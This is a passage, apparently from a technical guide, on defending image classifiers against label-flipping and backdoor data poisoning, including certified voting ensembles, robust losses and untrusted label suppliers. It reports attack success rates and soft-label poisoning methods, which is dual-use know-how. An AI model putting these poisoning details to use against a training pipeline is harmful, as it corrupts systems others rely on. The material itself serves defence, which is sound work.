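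Published results can have the opposite problem, because researchers often have clean labels that a defender would lack. For DivideMix under 60% BadLabel, the best test accuracy at any point in training was 28.4%, but accuracy had fallen to 16.2% by the end. Only someone with trusted labels could reliably stop at the better point. In a fair comparison, every method has the same trusted labels and the researchers report how many there were.

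### Which defences work together

The table lists some combinations and how strong the evidence for each is.

| Combination | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Features learned without labels, then a vote | Classifiers can learn from small parts, so the vote can certify more flips | Tested by Levine and Feizi |
| Pseudo-labels created within each part, then a vote | The certificates remain valid | Proved and tested by Gosch and colleagues |
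| Relabelling across the whole dataset, then a vote | The usual certificate no longer holds | Inference from the proof |
| Training on all labels, then fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation on trusted ones | Success of GCB fell to 1.8% | Tested by Xu and colleagues, without an adapted attack |
| Deleting suspicious images, then a robust loss | Should weaken scattered flips that the filter missed, but not a cluster | Inference; Dey and Islam tested only deletion and suggest a robust loss as an alternative to it |
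| Generalised cross-entropy with sharpness-aware minimisation | May help against random errors, but both can reinforce a cluster that the network has already learned | Inference |
| Label smoothing with backward correction | The two can cancel out | Follows from their formulas |

Relabelling breaks the voting certificate because a flip in one part can change labels in others. Suppose the defender first gives every image the majority label of its nearest neighbours. If one flip can change labels in up to ten parts, a lead that would otherwise cover 250 flips covers only 25. The same problem arises if the defender uses all the recorded labels to choose the settings for every model in the vote.

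On average, symmetric noise at rate η with K classes has the same effect as label smoothing at rate Kη/(K − 1). Backward correction reverses that effect, so smoothing at this rate undoes the correction exactly. With ten classes and 2% noise, the rate is 0.022. Smoothing at the common rate of 0.1 therefore cancels the correction and leaves ordinary smoothing at a rate of about 0.08.

### Random annotator errors

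If the errors are accidental, a linear classifier on frozen features is a good first choice. It did well on human labelling errors in tests by Zhu and colleagues, and it needs no estimate of the error rate. If no pretrained network suits the images, generalised cross-entropy is a simple alternative. DivideMix and ProMix are more attractive at error rates of 20% or more, where they beat ordinary training by over 13 points in the symmetric-noise tests in *BadLabel*. Any gain is likely to be small at an error rate of 2%.

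The defender can tune these methods on held-out data with its recorded labels, provided that the correct label is still the most common one for every kind of image. A second group of annotators can check this by relabelling a few hundred images from each class. If most of the disagreements fall on one kind of image, the defender should treat them as a possible sign of an attack.

### One untrusted supplier

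If one supplier labels 5,000 of the 50,000 images and the defender trusts the other labels, the safest choice is to ignore the supplier's labels but keep the images for learning features. This probably lowers accuracy only slightly when the features are good, since Levine and Feizi's classifiers reached 89.1% with only 1,000 labels each.

If the defender needs those labels, how images are assigned matters. Under random assignment, the supplier would label only about 120 of the 1,200 similar dogs, so correct labels would still outnumber wrong ones by about nine to one. Robust losses and neighbour checks should then work as they do for scattered errors. This reasoning does not extend to backdoors. With 1,000 flipped labels, FLIP's success rate fell from 99.4% to 15.7% when the attacker saw only a fifth of the data, but GCB succeeded 90.3% of the time when the attacker had access to a tenth.

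The defender can also keep all the supplier's labels in separate parts of a voting ensemble. With 1,000 parts of 50 labels each, the supplier's 5,000 labels would fill 100 parts and control 100 votes, so a prediction that leads by more than 200 votes is safe however many of those labels are false. Spreading the labels over all the parts would let the supplier influence every vote. The guarantee follows from the voting proof, but Levine and Feizi sorted images by pixel values and did not test grouping labels by supplier.

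If a teacher model supplies the labels as probabilities, counting flipped labels can miss the poison. Jha and colleagues made labels that were 80% the true class and 20% a corrupted label. The true class was still the most likely one in every label, yet the backdoor succeeded 99.0% of the time on a ResNet-32. Keeping only the most likely class would have removed all the poison in that case. An attacker who controls the teacher could then flip some labels outright, so the defender would still need one of the other protections.

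### A prediction that needs a certificate

For a high-stakes prediction, the defender should start with features learned without labels and choose the certified method by how many label flips it must withstand. A vote of 1,000 linear classifiers suits up to a few hundred flips. It cannot certify any prediction against the 1,000 flips of the running example, but a single strongly regularised support vector machine can certify some. The system can then answer automatically only when the prediction is certified against the full number of flips, and send every other case to a person. The defender can use a trusted test set to measure how many cases would go to a person and how often the certified answers are right.

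The certified model has to make the decision itself, because the certificate would not cover answers from a more accurate, uncertified network that overrides it when the two disagree. A defender can still use the second network if it only sends more cases to a person, since the guarantee then holds for every answer the system gives automatically.

Testing is still worthwhile because software can violate a proof's assumptions. If the tester changes a certified answer with fewer flips than the certificate allows, the implementation has a mistake. Likely causes are random seeds that vary between runs, features trained on the poisoned labels, and settings chosen using those labels.
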